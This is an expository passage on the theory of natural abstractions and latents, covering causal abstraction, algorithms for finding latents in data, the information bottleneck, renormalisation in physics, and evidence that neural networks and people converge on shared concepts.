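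Each step also adds error. One room leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the heating, and one sensor, a layer further down, leaves 0.680 bits. Adding sensors to a single room cannot reduce this uncertainty below 0.469 bits. To determine the heating, you have to group the rooms, perhaps by floor, and treat each group as one observable. The list of observables therefore changes from layer to layer.

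### Parts and instances

The variables in L can be parts of one system, such as small patches of a spinning gear. H is then the gear's rotation speed and material, and what remains is the small defects specific to each patch. The variables can also be instances of one kind, such as individual trees. H is then what trees are like in general, and what remains is detail specific to each tree, such as its number of leaves.

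A gear is part of a gearbox and also an instance of the kind "gear", so both ladders can start from it. The state of the gearbox changes from second to second, while facts about gears in general barely change. Ruthenis's sequence switches ladders near the top, because cells are parts of an organism but an organism is an instance of a species.

Someone also has to decide which atoms belong to the gear and which plants belong in the set of trees. Ruthenis calls this an open question and suggests searching for sets that have a natural latent other than a constant. That would rule out random collections of atoms but not half a gear, whose patches also share a rotation speed.

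### Moving up and down

Once you have H, the distribution P(H | L) takes you up a level and P(L | H) takes you down. If both sensors in a room report "warm", going up gives a 98.8% chance that the room is warm. Going down from a warm room gives an 81% chance that both sensors report "warm", an 18% chance that they disagree and a 1% chance that both report "cold".

Much practical reasoning consists of moving between layers of abstraction. Wentworth's examples in *Public Static* are predicting a material's bulk properties from its microscopic structure, then predicting from those properties whether a table is safe to sit on. Someone estimating the global effects of an asteroid impact has to go down to orbits and chemical reactions, then back up to countries.

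If you go down from H and then up again, you get nearly the same H, because redundancy makes it recoverable from the details, but going up from L and then down gives you new details that fit the same H, much as in resampling. Ruthenis considers both moves routine compared with finding H in the first place, which he takes to be the core of philosophical reasoning.

### Why a layer has to fit its whole domain

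A set of concepts can describe one system well and fail on another. Ruthenis's example is phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials released. Burning 12 grams of charcoal leaves almost nothing solid, so the phlogiston must have weighed about 12 grams. Burning 24 grams of magnesium leaves 40 grams of white powder, so the phlogiston must have weighed minus 16 grams.

In both cases, the product weighs as much as the fuel and the oxygen together. The charcoal combined with 32 grams of oxygen and drifted away as 44 grams of gas, while the magnesium combined with 16 grams of oxygen and stayed where it was.

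In terms of latents, phlogiston fails redundancy across instances because the weight inferred from one experiment contradicts the weight inferred from another. Its defenders could posit a different kind of phlogiston for each material, but then the summary would grow as long as the list of results. Ruthenis compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits the data it was built on but no other data. He says a good ontology must be compact, predict accurately, and work for all or almost all systems in its domain.

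He also reads the rivalry between schools of psychology as evidence that none of them has found the right H. The rivalry is weaker evidence than the phlogiston case, because the mind may consist of several domains, each with its own good summary.

### Abstraction factors

In 2025 Ruthenis developed this picture into a full hierarchy. For every group of observables, take the information that all its members carry, then remove whatever a larger group containing it already shares. If anything is left, it is an abstraction factor. In his main example, a toy shop sells six items:

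| | Product | Toy | Car | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two toy cars | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A car built from bricks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two other construction toys | yes | yes | no | yes |
| An item that is not a toy | yes | no | no | no |

Each column is a factor, and each item also has details of its own. A factor corrects the factors above it, so it may mean nothing by itself. Suppose a typical product in the shop costs $20, toys cost $5 less, and toy cars cost a further $3 less. The "toy" factor then contains "$5 less", which is useless until you know what to subtract it from. To recover the ordinary concept of a toy car, you add the factors together, which gives a price of $12.

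Factors are natural latents in a conditional sense. Given the other three factors, "car" is a natural latent over the three cars. "Car" and "construction" together are not a natural latent over any group, because only one item has both.

Some things have more levels of abstraction than others. A toy car has two layers between "product" and its own details, while the item that is not a toy has none. Ruthenis compares Earth, which has cells, organisms and societies, with Mars, which lacks those layers. No single level of detail would therefore suit the whole world. Factors can also exist side by side, as when one person belongs to both a company and a political movement. Wentworth similarly told Daniel Filan on AXRP that whales resemble fish in body shape and other mammals in their genes and metabolism, and that he didn't think the two categories exclude each other.

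This arrangement closely resembles condensation, which also assigns a latent to each set of observables. Ruthenis goes further by trying to include synergistic information, which exists only in combinations of variables. If X1 and X2 are independent coin tosses, you can't tell whether they match from either one alone, only from both together. The concept "dog" is somewhat similar, because you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, but you can from a skull or a strand of DNA. Ruthenis therefore treats "dog" as redundant across such features, each of which is a combination of many atoms. This holds only if you already know that you are looking at an ordinary animal, since a statue can also have a dog's head.

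The proposal is promising but unfinished. Adding a variable for whether the two coin tosses match gives three bits of description for a system with only two bits of entropy, and Ruthenis had only a tentative idea of how to avoid this double counting. He was also unsure how to define redundant and synergistic variables exactly. The procedure also examines every subset of the observables, and 100 observables have more than 10^30 subsets.

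### Causal abstraction

Natural latents concern what someone can infer from observation, while causal abstraction, a rival account of levels, concerns the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gave an influential definition of causal abstraction. A structural equation model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes and random noise. An intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value.

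Let X be the low-level variables and Y the high-level ones. A map τ summarises each state of X as a state of Y, and a map ω translates each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed intervention i,

the distribution of τ(X) after i = the distribution of Y after ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.

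For example, two heaters warm a room that would otherwise be at 10°C. X1 and X2 are their power settings in kilowatts, and the summary is the total, X1 + X2. In one case, each kilowatt from either heater adds 4 degrees. In the other, the second heater stands by an open window and adds only 2 degrees per kilowatt.

| Settings | Total | Temperature with equal heaters | Temperature with one by the window |
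|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW and 2 kW | 3 kW | 22°C | 18°C |
| 2 kW and 1 kW | 3 kW | 22°C | 20°C |

Setting the total to 3 kW has only one possible result when the heaters are equal, and the two routes always agree. When one heater is by the window, the result also depends on how the power is divided between the heaters, so no model that contains only the total can be right.

Cholesterol research had this problem. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues cite the current consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease.

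They also prove that in linear systems with many causes and many effects, the average cause and the average effect form a valid causal model if every cause has the same total influence and interventions set all the causes or all the effects at once. The restriction on interventions matters because if you set only the first heater and the second varies at random, you have not set the total, so no intervention on the total corresponds to what you did.

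In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern objected that this definition is too permissive. Because ω can be chosen separately from τ, a contrived choice of ω can make two different models count as transformations of each other. In their version, τ determines which interventions correspond. They call an abstraction strong if it allows every intervention on the high-level variables. This is the most informative case because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, the results of all such interventions are enough to identify the whole causal model.

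Real summaries seldom satisfy the condition exactly. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures the gap between the two routes with the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence that Lorell used to repair the resampling theorem. If the true answer is always 18°C, this distance is the same whether the high-level model predicts 19°C or 90°C, because the two distributions don't overlap in either case. The definition in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) doesn't specify a measure, so one could use a measure that counts 19°C as a smaller error than 90°C.

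A variable can be a causal abstraction without being a natural latent, or the reverse. If the two heaters are equal, the total of their settings is a perfect causal summary. But if people set them independently, the settings share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant. The state of a room, in contrast, is a good natural latent over two groups of sensors, but holding a flame to one group changes its readings without warming the room, and no intervention on the room's state corresponds to that change.

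### When any network fits any algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements that pass this check. An alignment map re-describes each layer in new coordinates and specifies which part of the state corresponds to each variable in the algorithm.

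Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves complete information about the input.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
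- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the theorem holds. Because the input can still be recovered from a layer, a powerful enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm. After the swap, it can set the network to an internal state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so the network need not have used it.

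The experiments went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task. Yet a flexible map reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, while linear maps came close only on a fully trained model.

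One response is to allow only linear maps, but networks appear to encode some concepts non-linearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to permit. Testing the map on new cases is more promising. The flexible maps worked on unseen test sentences but failed when the names were also new, which suggests they had partly memorised the names.

Natural latents avoid this problem, but only because the observables are fixed beforehand. Their definition has no adjustable map, and any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. An unrestricted alignment map can mix all the neurons in a layer, just as changing from positions to centre of mass and separation mixes the positions of two particles. Neither theory constrains much unless we limit how the variables may be mixed.

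### Variables that predict their own future

Physicists often use another test: a good set of high-level variables should predict its own future. If H_t is a summary of the full state L_t at time t, this means that

P(H_t+1 | L_t) = P(H_t+1 | H_t)

The dynamics of H are called closed when knowing the details as well as the current summary doesn't improve predictions of the next summary. This resembles causal abstraction, with time passing instead of an intervention, because waiting and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then applying the high-level law.

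The test shows which variables are missing from a description. A thrown ball's position alone doesn't predict its next position, but its position and velocity together predict the next values of both. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a mouse fleeing a cat can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, but it needs to know the cat's position and direction of movement.

Chaos can prevent closure. Wentworth described a system whose state is a single number written in binary, where the first ten digits at each step depend on the first eleven digits one step earlier and the first twelve digits two steps earlier. However many digits a summary keeps, predicting the same number of digits at the next step requires one more. This is why approximate positions are a poor summary of a gas.

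Closure is easier to satisfy than the conditions for a natural latent. A train's position and velocity may satisfy closure, because they can predict its future motion as long as details like a scratch on the paint don't affect it. But they don't mediate between the train's earlier and later states. A scratch today also predicts a scratch tomorrow, so a summary that mediates would have to include the scratch.

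Closure is also too easy to satisfy by itself. A constant predicts its own future, and so does a complete description of every atom. Whether a clock's second hand points to an odd or even number of seconds also predicts its own future, but tells you almost nothing else. We can use closure to confirm that a proposed level is self-contained, but we need something else to explain why anyone would care about that level.

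### Are levels discrete?

A gear's rotation matters to someone a metre away, but that detail is lost from another galaxy. Chan and colleagues asked whether there are clearly separate levels of abstraction between these extremes or a gradual transition. The theorems they reviewed don't settle this, because they define all the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate abstractions.

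A calculation with invented numbers suggests looking for a range of distances over which the useful summary hardly changes. Suppose a gear carries 1,000 bits of atomic detail, which shrink by a factor of about 2.7 with every nanometre of distance, and 10 bits about its rotation, which shrink by the same factor every 100 metres. About 10.05 bits remain at 10 nanometres and 9.9 bits at a metre, even though the distance is a hundred million times greater. At a kilometre, less than a thousandth of a bit remains.

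A level of abstraction is a wide range of scales over which observers would choose nearly the same summary, almost regardless of how much error they tolerate. Without such a range, as in a tree with branches of every size, the level depends on the error tolerated. Whether levels are discrete therefore depends on the system.

Distance doesn't always put layers of abstraction in a single order. Filan imagined a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and the occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that which information survives depends on the direction in which you move away. The episode, for example, is shared information only within the cone of air that its beam covers.

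Computer chips have unusually clean levels of abstraction because engineers build in gaps between them. A logic gate treats any voltage well above a threshold as a 1 and passes on a clean 1, so small voltage errors disappear at each gate while the logical value is preserved through millions of gates. If a voltage lingers near the threshold, the gate may output something between 0 and 1, and an engineer has to model the voltages themselves to predict what happens next.

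## Algorithms that look for abstractions in data

The definitions so far let you check a proposed latent, such as the bias of a die, but you need an algorithm to find a new one. The algorithm takes the joint distribution of the observables, or samples from it, and returns a rule P(Λ | X1, …, Xn), which gives the probability of each value of the latent for every combination of observed values. It also returns the mediation and redundancy errors. For normally distributed variables, a few matrices can represent all of this.

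Most systems have no such shortcut. The joint distribution of 100 binary variables has 2^100 entries, about 10^30. In a 2021 project update, Wentworth gave the example of a chair, where predicting some patches of wood from others would require a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of patches. *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) describes the direct calculation as working out which states of one part of a system lead to the same predictions about another. In general this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Wentworth was still optimistic, reasoning that more compact methods must exist because brains have abstractions without exponentially large amounts of space.

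### Connected groups

For two observables and a small table, the mechanical test for an exact natural latent can also be used to find one. It links the values that can occur together, labels the connected groups, and checks whether the observables are independent within each group. On the two-block table, it returns the block label after looking at each cell only once or twice.

A small leak between the blocks, such as the 1% noise considered earlier, joins all the values into one group, so the method returns a constant. When the method is run on samples, more data makes this worse, because each sample has a 0.5% chance of crossing between the blocks and one crossing is enough to merge the groups. The method therefore has about a 61% chance of finding both blocks in 100 samples, but less than a 1% chance in 1,000.

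An obvious fix is to ignore any link that is much rarer than it would be if the observables were independent. In the leaky table, cells inside a block are 1.99 times as likely as under independence and cells outside the blocks are 0.01 times as likely, so almost any threshold separates them. But a threshold of one half would also split the readings of the two temperature sensors into a warm group and a cold group, even though the sensors disagree 18% of the time. So a threshold can suggest a latent, but you still have to compute the latent's errors.

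Another repair is to look for a function of X1 and a function of X2 that correlate as strongly as possible. Statisticians call the strength of that correlation the maximal correlation, and standard matrix methods can compute it for a finite table. It is 1 when the table has separate groups. It is 0.99 in the leaky table, where the best functions are the block labels, and 0.64 for the sensors.

### Resampling once

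Wentworth and Lorell's *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024) constructs a latent for any number of observables. Wentworth's 2022 definition resampled a system for a very long time, but this construction does it only once:

1. For each observable Xi, draw a new value Xi′ from its distribution given the original values of all the other observables.
2. Make these draws independently of one another.
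3. Use the whole list of new values, X′, as the latent.

Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same loaded die. To replace the first batch, you estimate the bias from the other 1,000 rolls, draw a bias that fits them, and simulate 500 new rolls. After you replace every batch this way, the new rolls still reflect the bias but not the random details of the original rolls.

On the two-block table, X1′ is a random value from the block of X2, and X2′ is a random value from the block of X1. Together they preserve only the label. The leak does little harm here, since each redundancy error is 0.035 bits. The connected groups, by contrast, found nothing.

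For X′, a small redundancy error guarantees a small mediation error. Let R stand for all the observables except Xj. Then

I(Xj; R | X′) = H(R | X′) − H(R | X′, Xj) ≤ H(R | Xj′) − H(R | X′, Xj) = H(R | Xj) − H(R | X′, Xj) = I(X′; R | Xj)

The inequality holds because X′ includes Xj′, so it leaves no more uncertainty about R than Xj′ alone does. The next step holds because the redrawn Xj′ relates to the other observables exactly as Xj does.

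Wentworth and Lorell also proved that X′ is nearly as good as any other latent, a property they called competitive optimality. If some latent Λ over three observables has a mediation error of ε_m and redundancy errors of at most ε_r, then the redundancy errors of X′ are at most 9ε_m + 7ε_r. The main use of this result is to show that no latent has very small errors when the error for X′ is large.

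The mistake that Gillen and Harwood found in October 2025 was in a different result with a similar name. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* redraws a latent from one observable, while the 2024 construction redraws the observables. The faulty step treated KL divergence as a squared distance, and the 2024 proof has no such step. The chain rule also gives an independent proof for three observables, with a better constant:

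1. Any two observables share at most ε_m + ε_r bits once you know the third. For example, I(X1; X3 | X2) ≤ I(X1; Λ | X2) + I(X1; X3 | Λ, X2).
2. If you know X1 and X2, then X3 tells you at most 2(ε_m + ε_r) more about X′. This is because X3′ does not depend on X3, and step 1 limits what X3 can add about X1′ and X2′.
3. What X2 and X3 add about X′ once you know X1 is at most I(X′; Λ | X1) + I(X′; X2 | Λ, X1) + I(X′; X3 | Λ, X1, X2).
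4. The first of these terms is at most ε_r. The third is at most 2(ε_m + ε_r), by step 2. The second is at most ε_m more than that, because X2 and X3 may still share ε_m bits given Λ.

The total is 5(ε_m + ε_r), so the optimality guarantee survives the later correction. It still requires at least three observables.

Wentworth and Lorell tried the construction on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's own spread. They compared X′, calculated only from the distribution of the measurements, with the quantity itself. The errors are in bits:

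| | True quantity | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, from one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, from all but one | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X′ matches the true quantity almost perfectly. Both have a large error in the second row because one measurement is much less informative than 24. If the constants 9 and 7 also apply to 24 observables, as Wentworth and Lorell assumed, no latent in this system can have all its errors below about 0.13 bits.

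The construction requires the distribution of each observable given all the others, which is hard to obtain in a large system. The latent is also as large as the data. In the die example it consists of 1,500 simulated rolls. Five numbers would be enough, but the procedure doesn't show this. The theory identifies which information to pass on but gives little help with how to represent it, which Wentworth listed as an open problem at the end of 2025.

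When a reader asked how to find the natural latents in a large language model, Wentworth replied that he expected people to find a candidate signal by any method and then check whether it satisfies the conditions for a natural latent. He had once thought of resampling as the central method, but now saw it mainly as a way to rule out better latents, for instance when designing a toy environment. He called the best way to check the conditions "a big open question". Possible approaches include running statistical tests on samples and trying to prove from the model's structure that the conditions hold.

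### Triples of variables

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The quantities to check are I(X1; X2 | X3), I(X1; X3 | X2) and I(X2; X3 | X1). These are the stochastic errors of X3 as a latent over X1 and X2. Each of the three variables is therefore a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

The search needs only a small table for each triple of variables, not the full joint distribution. A dataset with 1,000 variables has about 166 million triples. Three sensors in one room form a moderately good triple. Any two readings share 0.320 bits of information, and this falls to 0.091 bits once you know the third.

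Three unrelated variables also pass the test with no error, so the algorithm must also check that the members of a triple share a substantial amount of information. Chance patterns in a finite sample can look like shared information. If each variable has ten values, 10,000 samples produce a spurious error of about 0.06 bits on average. If each has 100 values, the table for one triple has a million cells, and 10,000 samples would leave most of them empty.

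Wentworth and Lorell's next step was to compute the deterministic feature that the three variables share. The theorem of August 2026 doesn't show how to do this, and Lorell lists a constructive proof among the things he still wants.

### Minimising the errors directly

A computer can also search for a latent by adjusting the numbers that define it to lower the errors. For two binary observables and a binary latent, these numbers are the four probabilities that the latent is 1, one for each pair of observed values. In the symmetric case, Harwood and Gillen reduced the four numbers to one, whose best value is a root of a sixth-degree polynomial.

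For larger tables, they used two nested searches. The outer search varied the joint distribution of two three-valued observables, and the inner search looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. The worst ratios between the two latents' errors clustered around 1.79, except in a few runs where the inner search stopped at a poor solution.

Deterministic latents are finite in number, so for a tiny table you could try them all. There are 15 ways to divide the cells of a two-by-two table into groups, 21,147 for a three-by-three table, and about 10 billion for a four-by-four table.

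A numerical search can run without errors and still miss the worst case. Before Gillen and Harwood refuted the 2025 resampling lemma, Wentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for its worst case and found that resampling multiplied the total redundancy error by no more than about 4. One of the later counterexamples used probabilities as small as 10^−91. Ordinary computer arithmetic handles such cases badly, and an optimiser is unlikely to reach them.

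### The information bottleneck

Machine learning has had a working method with a similar aim since 1999, when Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published *The Information Bottleneck Method*. It compresses X1 into a summary T that keeps what is useful for predicting X2, by minimising

I(X1; T) − β × I(T; X2)

The first term penalizes keeping details of X1, and β sets the weight on each bit of prediction. The algorithm starts from a random summary and repeatedly reassigns each value of X1 to the summaries whose predictions are closest to its own. It requires the table for X1 and X2, and it may stop at a local optimum. On the two-block table, the best summary is a constant if β is below 1 and the block label if β is above 1.

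The bottleneck turns out to be a restricted search for natural latents. Because T depends only on X1, one redundancy error is exactly zero. The mediation error is I(X1; X2) − I(T; X2), and the other redundancy error is I(T; X1) − I(T; X2). The sum is

I(X1; X2) + I(T; X1) − 2 × I(T; X2)

The first term depends only on the data, and the rest is the bottleneck's objective with β = 2. Existing bottleneck software can therefore look for stochastic natural latents, but only ones that depend on a single observable. This restriction can increase the error. For a pair of fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, the best bottleneck summary has a total error of about 0.42 bits. When Harwood and Gillen let the latent depend on both bits, the best they found had a total error of 0.275 bits.

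The connection is especially close for normally distributed data. Suppose X1 and X2 are lists of numbers that split into independent pairs of components, each pair with its own correlation. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* finds that the best approximate latent explains just enough of each strongly correlated pair to bring its remaining correlation down to a common level, the "waterline", and leaves out every pair that starts below it. The bottleneck does the same, with its waterline at 1/√β, or 0.71 when β is 2.

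The essay predicts that as two observers move apart, the concepts they share will lose components one at a time rather than blur gradually. Suppose three components have correlations of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.75, and each correlation falls by 10% with every step of distance. If components disappear below a waterline of 0.71, the weakest is lost after one step, the next after three and the last after four. This would help explain why levels of abstraction seem discrete, but the essay acknowledges that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian.

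### Causal states

In computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded in 1989, two pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same prediction of its future. For example, a random sequence of zeros and ones might always have a 0 after a 1, and be equally likely to have either digit after a 0. Its past can be arbitrarily long, but it has only two causal states, "the last digit was 0" and "the last digit was 1".

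For two observables, the same recipe merges values of X1 that imply the same distribution for X2. It finds the label on the two-block table, and also on the leaky table, because the values 1 and 2 of X1 still imply the same distribution for X2. It fails if X1 and X2 are equal 90% of the time within each block, because then no two values of X1 imply the same distribution for X2, and the recipe returns X1 unchanged.

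Connected groups give the largest feature that both observables determine exactly, but this feature may not explain all the correlation between them. Causal states give the smallest function of X1 that does explain all the correlation, though X2 may not determine that function. The two methods agree if and only if a natural latent exists. Causal states also depend on direction, because the best summary of the past for predicting the future can differ from the best summary of the future for reconstructing the past.

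Cosma Shalizi and Kristina Klinkner published an algorithm in 2004 that applies this idea to data. It puts two histories in different groups only when a statistical test shows that their predictions differ. Shalizi had earlier defined local causal states for systems spread out in space. Two points have the same local causal state when the surroundings that could have influenced them give the same predictions about the points they can influence. In 2019, Adam Rupe and colleagues used these states to find vortices and other coherent structures in fluid flows without labelled examples.

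### Coarse variables in physics

Physicists often simplify a model of a material by replacing each small block with a single variable and then repeating the step, a procedure called renormalisation. Choosing the variable is the hard part. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel automated the choice in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group* (2018). They divided a grid into a small block, a buffer zone around it and the environment beyond. A neural network then learned to summarise the block in a few bits that carried as much information as possible about the environment. The buffer excludes correlations between immediate neighbours.

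This is very close to Wentworth's first definition of abstraction, as information that is still relevant far away. On the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, the network found the overall magnetisation of the block, which physicists had used since the 1960s. It also worked on a grid covered with dominoes, where the right variable is much less obvious. Koch-Janusz and Ringel added decoy variables to the domino grid, strongly correlated with their neighbours but irrelevant at a distance, and the network ignored them.

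Patrick Lenggenhager and colleagues showed in 2020 that a summary that captures all the information about the environment generally doesn't lengthen the range of the interactions, so the simplified system stays simple. In 2021, Doruk Efe Gökmen and colleagues made the method much faster with newer ways of estimating mutual information, and Amit Gordon and colleagues connected it to the information bottleneck. None of these methods requires the summary to be recoverable from several parts of the system separately, so they don't guarantee translation between agents. But they recover recognisable physical variables from simulations, which the natural-abstraction programme set out to do in 2021 and has not yet done.

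### Trials of the natural-abstraction methods

Wentworth began with linear systems. *Computing Natural Abstractions* describes experiments on a random network of about 50,000 normally distributed variables, each a weighted sum of its upstream neighbours plus noise. He picked two groups of variables far apart, calculated the covariances between them, and counted the nonzero singular values of the resulting matrix. This count is how many numbers a summary of one group needs to predict the other. In an example from his slides for the Topos Institute, the singular values begin at 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so a single number accounts for nearly all of the covariance.

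He hoped to extend this to chaotic systems by treating each small region as linear. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he explains that the plan failed. A linear approximation describes only a small neighbourhood, which isn't enough to tell what information chaos will erase.

Two simple rules show the problem with linear approximation. One doubles a number at every step. The other doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. A linear approximation cannot distinguish them because both rules double distances in any small region. But the second rule erases one binary digit of the starting number at every step, while the first loses no information. After six months Wentworth had dropped the linear approach, but he thought he was very close to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions, though he has not published one.

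In the summer of 2022, he ran what he called relatively simple checks on small neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The checks tested information at a distance, not the later definitions. He reported that calculating "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network had worked quite well, but gave no measurements. He later explained that by success he meant being able to "move any stuff in any natural way at all".

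In the most ambitious trial, in late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard image-generating network. Users would adjust natural latents inside the network, and if these matched human concepts, each adjustment would change something recognisable, such as the position of one person's head. They deliberately took the quickest and crudest option at every step. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth judged the results about as good as those of 2022, measured against a much higher standard. He called the project "a pretty major mistake", mainly because they learned so little from its failure. They had taken so many shortcuts that nobody could tell whether the theory or the implementation was at fault.

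They then spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, hoping natural latents could replace the summary variables that engineers choose by hand for simulations, but got no notable result. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator. In his update a year later, Wentworth reported no outcome from it and said their main focus had moved to finding the next piece of theory.

Later numerical work by Harwood, Gillen and Lorell tested conjectures on small invented distributions. Kirchner's condensation scores for language models come closer to a trial on real data, but they don't test natural latents. None of these trials both found a natural latent in real data, without anyone specifying it in advance, and reported its errors. Both the successes and the failures are weak evidence about the hypothesis, the failures because the methods were crude.

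### Choosing the variables

All these algorithms start from variables that someone has chosen, so they can't find that two particles are better described by their positions than by their centre of mass and separation. For the bottleneck, someone must also choose which variable to predict, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the size of the block and the buffer themselves.

An algorithm could search over groupings of the variables and keep those that have a good natural latent. But 100 variables can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10^29 ways, and this search also misses mixtures of variables, such as a centre of mass. The physicists' method greatly reduces the number of groupings by allowing only groups that are compact in space.

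The choice matters just as much for neural networks. Wentworth prefers studying image generators to language models because he wants to know about physical things such as dogs, and patterns in pixels relate to dogs more simply than patterns in words do. Several readers disagreed. One argued that pixels are a messy record of a scene from a single angle, whereas text already comes divided into useful concepts. Wentworth replied that this division is what he wants to explain. He is right if the aim is to test whether abstractions come from the world, because an algorithm that finds the concept "dog" in text may only have recovered a distinction that people put there.

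## Do people and neural networks converge on the same concepts?

The universality hypothesis is that most minds learn similar abstractions. The best evidence for it would be two capable learners that have similar abstractions even though their senses, training data and goals all differ. The best evidence against it would be two general-purpose learners that predict the same surroundings equally well, but nobody could work out either one's concepts from the other's.

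In most real comparisons, two learners may agree because they share an ancestor or a data set, or disagree because one of them never received the relevant information. A good test has to rule out these explanations. It also needs a measure of similarity on which unrelated learners score close to zero, which has been harder to achieve than it sounds.

### Children and words

Samuelson and McMurray (2017) retell a puzzle that Quine made famous. You are hunting with people whose language you don't know. A rabbit hops past and one of them shouts "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "hopping", "fluffy", "dinner" or "get it!". Children face this problem with every new word, yet they often need only a few examples to learn what it means. So, as Wentworth argued, they must have ruled out most of the possible meanings beforehand.

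Snedeker and Gleitman (2004) quote the claim that a child who can already form a concept may learn the word for it from very few uses, while a child who can't may fail to learn even a word that adults use constantly. On this view, a word is a label for something the child has already picked out. Infants also attach new words to whole objects more readily than to properties. That fits the theory of natural latents fairly well, since the parts of one rabbit carry far more information about each other than a rabbit and a fluffy slipper do.

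This is weak evidence about other minds, because all children inherit similar brains. According to Samuelson and McMurray, the most widely accepted explanation of how children learn words was for many years that they have specialised abilities or innate knowledge. Languages also adapt to their learners, because a word that children couldn't learn from a few examples would tend to fall out of use.

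### The platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name compares the images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real objects.

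You can't compare two lists number by number, because the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both representations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two have in common:

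score = average over items i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / 10

Identical neighbourhoods score 1, and unrelated ones score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models scored higher with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, equivalent to sharing between one and two neighbours out of ten. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

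Researchers have suggested three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasises the first reason most and argues that a sufficiently diverse set of tasks can produce convergence even when energy or computing power is limited.

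Huh and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. In the best such network, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This is the pointwise mutual information, whose average over all pairs is the ordinary mutual information. If two things each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.5% of the time, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that either one identifies the event. Images and sentences then have the same probabilities, so networks trained on either arrive at the same similarities.

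Real images and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence can't convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### Corrections to the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first is width. When representations contain thousands of numbers but are compared on only 1,024 items, chance correlations give even unrelated networks a high score on measures that use all the pairwise similarities. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances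 to match by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their images, then found the best match again. After many shuffles, they set the threshold t at the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if s was below t.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used global measure, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances.

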